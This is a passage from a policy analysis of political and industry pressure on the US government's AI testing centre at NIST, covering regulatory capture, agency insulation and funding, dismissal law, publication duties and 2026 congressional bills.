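Competition can also lead companies to ask for more intervention. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to say that users might be able to get around the safeguards on Anthropic's best models. By the following night, the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic, according to Axios. Anthropic said it had received explicit approval to release Fable 5.

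This is the best-documented case of a company bypassing the centre, and it shows how quickly a large firm can reach a cabinet member and get results. But Amazon reported a danger rather than hiding one, and its concern may have been justified. The government had also threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign company's access to Mythos, so the call may only have hastened the decision.

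A search for industry capture should therefore focus on matters where companies agree. OpenAI, a16z and Leading the Future all want national rules for AI development to override state laws, and few American developers would object to help against foreign regulation. The centre's duty to provide that help deserves more suspicion than the halt to its reports, on which the industry and the government's critics disagreed less than one might expect.

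### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss's standard requires a definite public interest, a shift away from it, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift. Even the public interest is hard to define here, because Congress has never passed a statute saying what the centre is for. A reasonable substitute is that people should be able to read what the government learns about dangerous AI models, apart from details that would help an attacker. By that definition, the halt was a shift away from the public interest, and the new mandate was at least a risk to it.

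Nobody has shown that the industry caused either one. Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit technology companies, but no altered finding is publicly known. The evidence therefore doesn't meet the standard for the mandate, the departures or the halt. Pressure of this kind often leaves no public record, so government documents and testimony would be much better evidence than more letters from companies.

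| Evidence | What would suggest capture | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The June 2026 instruction and the emails about it | A company or investor asked for the halt | Officials discussed only security or who should control testing |
| A list of finished reports that officials withheld | They withheld bad results for American models and wanted to release good ones | They withheld good and bad results alike |
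| Drafts of the June 2025 mandate, with comments | The duty to oppose foreign rules came from a company | Officials wrote it before hearing from companies |
| Notes of calls with McCune, Jassy and other executives | They asked for changes to the centre shortly before officials made them | They did not discuss the centre, or asked officials to strengthen it |
| Sworn testimony from Burns, Fall and Cairncross | Someone acting for a company wanted a finding softened or delayed | The disputes were about Anthropic or about who was in charge |

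The list of withheld reports would be the easiest to release safely. Congress could ask for each report's date, the developer's name and whether the result was better or worse than the developer had claimed, without learning how to carry out an attack.

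## Legal and financial protections for technical agencies

The NIST centre has very little legal protection. A commerce secretary can rewrite its tasks, replace its director and hold back its reports without asking Congress, and Congress decides every year whether to fund it. Several members of Congress want to write the centre into law. How much that would help depends on whether insulating an agency from political control reduces capture or just moves it elsewhere.

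### Barkow's case for insulation

Lawyers usually call an agency independent if the president can dismiss its head only for a good reason. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argues that this definition is too narrow. Legislators often create independent agencies to protect the public from well-organised industries, and an industry that can't get an agency's head dismissed can apply pressure in other ways. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1993 to 2001, recalled that its overseers in Congress constantly threatened to cut its budget if it regulated aggressively, which its protection from the president did not prevent.

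Barkow, a law professor at New York University, therefore recommends other features for agencies that face one-sided pressure:

- a source of money outside the annual budget;
- required qualifications for the agency's leaders, and limits on working for the industry afterwards;
- no veto over its decisions for another agency that is easier to influence;
- a role for the states, whose elected attorneys general can act when a federal agency won't;
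- the means to collect politically useful information and publish it.

The last of these is closest to a technical agency's ordinary work. Voters seldom organise to defend an agency, partly because they don't know what it is doing, but Barkow thinks findings of real interest to the public can get enough voters to pay attention.

She accepts that her design weakens accountability to voters, because control over public money is one of the main ways they hold a government to account, and an agency with its own income escapes some of that control.

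### The case against it

An agency protected from its overseers still deals regularly with the industry. The industry has data the agency needs, can take it to court, and may be its officials' next employer. Overseers are best placed to correct an agency that becomes too friendly with the industry, but insulating the agency from them also makes that correction harder. Immunity raised the same difficulty in the model of bribes and threats, where protecting an official from threats could make the official cheaper to bribe.

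The best example comes from Barkow herself. The Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency regulated different kinds of American bank and were funded by fees from those banks, so neither Congress nor the president could easily cut their funding. But a bank could switch regulators with little difficulty by changing its legal form, and its fees went with it. The two offices therefore depended on the industry for money instead of on Congress, and they competed for banks by overriding the state consumer protection laws that would otherwise have applied.

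Insulation from the president can also leave an agency more dependent on Congress, as Chief Justice Roberts argued in *Slaughter*.

Bagley (2010), replying to Barkow in *Agency Hygiene*, points out that her proposals largely do not address what to do about an agency that an industry has already captured. He thinks politicians then need good information about the capture and the will to end it. Insulating such an agency would probably make things worse, because it would protect the officials the industry had won over.

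A protection against one threat can work at first and then fail when pressure shifts to another. Suppose an agency values publishing a finding at 3. If it publishes, there is a 5% chance that Congress will cut its budget, a loss of 40, and a 10% chance that the president's appointees will dismiss its director, a loss of 20. Each threat has an expected loss of 2, for a total of 4, so the agency doesn't publish. A law that ends Congress's control over the agency's budget removes the first threat, and the agency publishes because 3 is more than 2. But the firm that wanted to suppress the finding may then put all its effort into influencing the president's appointees. If that doubles the chance of a dismissal to 20%, the expected loss returns to 4 and the agency again doesn't publish.

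A protection is therefore worth most when the remaining levers are harder to use than the one it blocks.

### Budgets and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to protect people who borrow from banks and other lenders. It is the best recent test of financial insulation, although it makes binding rules and so is not a technical agency. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, saw the new law as an unusual chance to test theories of agency design in practice.

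The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requests its funding from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead of asking Congress for an annual budget. The Federal Reserve must provide the money up to a legal cap. It has funded the bureau every year since 2011 and has never refused a request, according to Payment Expert (2026).

Lenders argued that this arrangement broke the constitutional rule that public money can be spent only under an appropriation made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation need only be a law that authorises spending from a particular source for stated purposes. Congress can therefore fund an agency without voting on its budget every year.

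Congress can also reduce an agency's permanent funding by passing a new law. In July 2025 President Trump signed a tax and spending law that cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding cap by 46%, from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Permanent funding had protected the bureau for 14 years, including two in which Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

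The more surprising threat came from the bureau's own acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director. Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB’s Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* reports that in November 2025 the bureau told a court it expected to run out of money early in 2026. The law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which Justice Department lawyers had interpreted to mean profits. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since September 2022, so under that interpretation the bureau had no money to request.

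Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled on 30 December that "earnings" meant gross income and that the bureau must keep requesting funding. According to Fortune (2025), she called the new reading she rejected an "unsupported and transparent attempt" to starve the bureau of money. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) argues that she was wrong and that her interpretation creates a constitutional problem of its own. According to PYMNTS, Vought told the judge on 9 January that he had requested the money.

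The bureau entered 2026 with the same funding source, a much lower funding cap, and a court order limiting how far its own leaders could shrink it. The order's future was uncertain because the full appeals court had agreed to reconsider it and scheduled a hearing for February.

Financial insulation protects an agency only if its head wants the money. The Supreme Court weakened the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's financial insulation in 2020 when it ruled that presidents could dismiss the bureau's director at will, which allowed a president to install one who didn't want the money.

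A testing body could charge developers for its tests instead of drawing on public money. That would free it from the yearly budget, but if developers could switch to a more lenient tester, it would risk the same problem as the banking offices. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has a weaker protection, which lets it send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time. Barkow notes that it still went decades without an increase.

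### Leaders and the law of dismissal

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission because he wanted commissioners who shared his views. By law, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld the limit on dismissals. The Court distinguished the case from a 1926 decision that let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because it described the commission's powers as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive.

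That protection was always weaker than it looked. Barkow reports that Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush took an average of 20 months to get majorities from their own party on independent commissions, which then tended to follow the president's priorities. A president could also demote the chair of many commissions without waiting for a term to end.

*Trump v. Slaughter* then ended the protection for the Federal Trade Commission, and probably for dozens of similar bodies. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Court reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", which includes making rules, deciding cases and suing companies. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

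A laboratory that only publishes findings does none of those three things, so Congress might still be able to protect its director. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. But Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, which gives a laboratory little to rely on.

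The director of a unit inside a department may have a stronger claim to protection from dismissal, because he or she is probably at most an "inferior officer", an official who works under a more senior one. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of certain inferior officers, and *Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress still can. A law protecting the NIST centre's director would therefore have some chance of surviving a legal challenge, though the lawsuit could outlast the director's term.

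Congress has safer options, but each has a drawback. It could require the Senate to confirm a director, which would make a president choose more carefully but could leave the post empty for longer. It could also put a board in charge and require votes from both parties before the board acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that rules like this can stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. At a testing body, that would help anyone who wanted to stop it from publishing.

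Required qualifications are a milder remedy. Barkow gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration, where presidents need someone with scientific expertise. Its heads have often supported drug regulation whatever the president's position. Such requirements narrow the president's choice, but a president can usually find a qualified person who agrees with the White House. Barkow would add a ban of a year or two on jobs that involve dealing with the agency, and higher pay to compensate. These measures matter more as the other protections get stronger, because firms that can't threaten a director have more reason to offer rewards.

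### Mandates set by statute or by order

A new order can change or end a mandate that rests only on an earlier one. The NIST centre received new tasks in June 2025 and later took its latest name, and neither change needed a vote in Congress. The new name followed an order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September. If a statute had set the centre's tasks and name, Congress would have had to pass a new law to change them.

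A statute protects only what it requires. A secretary who stops a centre's tests of American models breaks the law only if the statute requires the tests ("shall") rather than permitting them ("may"). Even a firm duty leaves room to do the work slowly or badly, and it may be hard to find anyone with the right to sue.

A statute can also preserve a bad design. Barkow warns against making one agency both promote an industry and protect the public, because the industry's gains are easier to measure. The US Forest Service put timber ahead of conservation for this reason. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and oversaw its safety until Congress split it and gave safety to a separate commission. The NIST centre has a similar conflict between its testing and its duty to oppose foreign regulation. Congress could make the conflict permanent by writing that duty into law, or end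 it by leaving the duty out and forbidding the centre to take it on.

The other drawback of a legal mandate is that it is hard to change. A list of the AI risks that seemed important in 2023 would have needed changes by 2026, and Congress is slow to make them. Britain's AI Security Institute has continued to publish unwelcome findings without any statute, so a legal mandate is not the only way to keep a testing body useful. But the institute depends on ministers who want it to continue.

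### Duties to publish

If the law requires an agency to publish a report within, say, 60 days of the last test, an official can no longer suppress it by leaving it unread. The official has to act to stop publication, and somebody may ask why.

Secrecy is manageable because Congress often requires an unclassified report and allows a classified annex for committees with security clearance. The public part of a report on an AI model could give its scores, and the annex could hold the methods an attacker might copy. The law would need to limit what officials can put in the annex, or they would be tempted to move every awkward result there. For example, it could require them to give the committees a written reason for each omission from the public part.

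Barkow also suggests that an agency should have its own research staff, with enough money to produce reports, and should be able to testify to Congress without prior clearance. Agencies normally have to send their testimony to the White House budget office first, which gives interest groups another place to apply pressure.

A duty to publish findings could result in less information. Staff who must publish whatever they find can still avoid trouble by not testing a model, so the law would also have to specify which models they must test. And as long as testing is voluntary, a developer that expects an embarrassing report can refuse to hand over its model. To prevent this, the law would need to require developers to submit their models, which would make the testing body much more like a regulator.

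### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has led the effort to write the centre into law. In 2024 the House Science Committee approved an earlier bill to create a centre that would evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press, but Congress did not enact it. The equivalent passage in Obernolte's bill omits those words, so legislators, like the administration, have changed their language.

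Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026 (AIP, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). A week later, the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The committee made what it called technical changes and added work on AI agents, understanding how models reach their outputs, and AI that does AI research.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (16 June 2026) would require the commerce secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The centre would have to evaluate American models and those of foreign adversaries. The White House would have to include the centre's director in any interagency discussions on AI policy, and the director could advise the National Security Council directly. These provisions might have given the centre a larger part in the export-control decision of June 2026, though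 its advice would not have been binding. The bill does not list opposing foreign regulation among the centre's duties, but it does not forbid it.

The draft would do little to limit the other means of political pressure. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the draft does not limit dismissal. It says the director "may" publish evaluations, which leaves the choice to the director rather than the secretary, but a director who can be dismissed at any time is likely to ask the secretary before publishing.

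One clause would give developers a new form of direct control by requiring their consent before the centre published any information they had provided for its work. Companies need some protection for trade secrets, but if officials read the clause broadly, it could cover test results that depend on access the developer gave. A company could then veto an unwelcome finding without going to a politician. Developers of Chinese models with downloadable weights would have no such veto, because the centre can test those models without their help. The centre would therefore probably publish more criticism of Chinese models than of American ones, as it has so far.

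The act would also expire five years after it became law, and the centre's mandate would lapse unless the overseers renewed it. In the fifth year, the mandate would therefore be about as vulnerable as the centre's budget.

### The $20 million ceiling

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money. Congress would still vote on the funding each year, so a hostile subcommittee could cut the centre's funds.

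Hardly anyone involved thought $20 million was enough. Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher figure, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the White House science director agreed the centre could use more. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a more practical obstacle, a House rule that prevents a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the 15-person limit on technical experts the centre could hire on special terms.

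### The Great American AI Act and a move out of NIST

The more ambitious draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years, Cybersecurity Dive reports. It would also move the centre out of NIST, keep it in the Commerce Department and have it license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. If developers can choose their auditor, auditors will have the same reason to be lenient that the banking offices had.

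The draft would also override many state AI laws, a provision most Democrats opposed. Barkow's argument counts against it because states are useful mainly when an industry has captured the federal agency, and the draft would weaken the states while giving that agency a larger role.

Moving the centre out of NIST would change who supervises it, but would not by itself block any means of political pressure. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, because the main purpose of the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security work. But the president can dismiss the secretary of any of these departments, and that secretary could hold back a report as easily as the commerce secretary could.

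A separate agency inside the Commerce Department would have more prestige and fewer layers of management above it, but having fewer layers could leave it more exposed to political pressure. Carpenter found that agencies with longer chains of command respond more slowly to budget signals. A separate agency could also lose the protection of NIST's scientific reputation, which makes interference embarrassing, as Secretary Weeks learned in 1953. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the secretary study a move but would not require it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence as part of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026)).

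By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. The AI Security and Innovation Act had got furthest, with a committee vote in June. Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the Great American AI Act by July, and Transformer judged that month that the dispute over state laws had almost ended its chances of passing in this Congress. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

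| Proposal | Budget | Mandate | Leadership | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Open; up to $20 million, with a yearly vote | Mostly blocked for five years | Open | Open; developers gain a veto over their information |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Open; up to $100 million, with a yearly vote | Mostly blocked | No protection reported | No duty to publish reported |
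| Move out of NIST alone | Open | Open without a statute | Open, under a different superior | Open |
| Duty to publish, with a classified annex | Open | Blocked for published reports only | Open | Mostly blocked |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would have prevented few of the changes since 2025. It would have stopped a secretary from dropping tests of American models, but the new mandate kept those tests anyway. The government could still have removed Collin Burns in April 2026 and pressed his successor to stop publishing in June. A requirement to publish would have made that pressure much harder to apply, and it would cost far less than the extra $80 million a year that Obernolte wanted.
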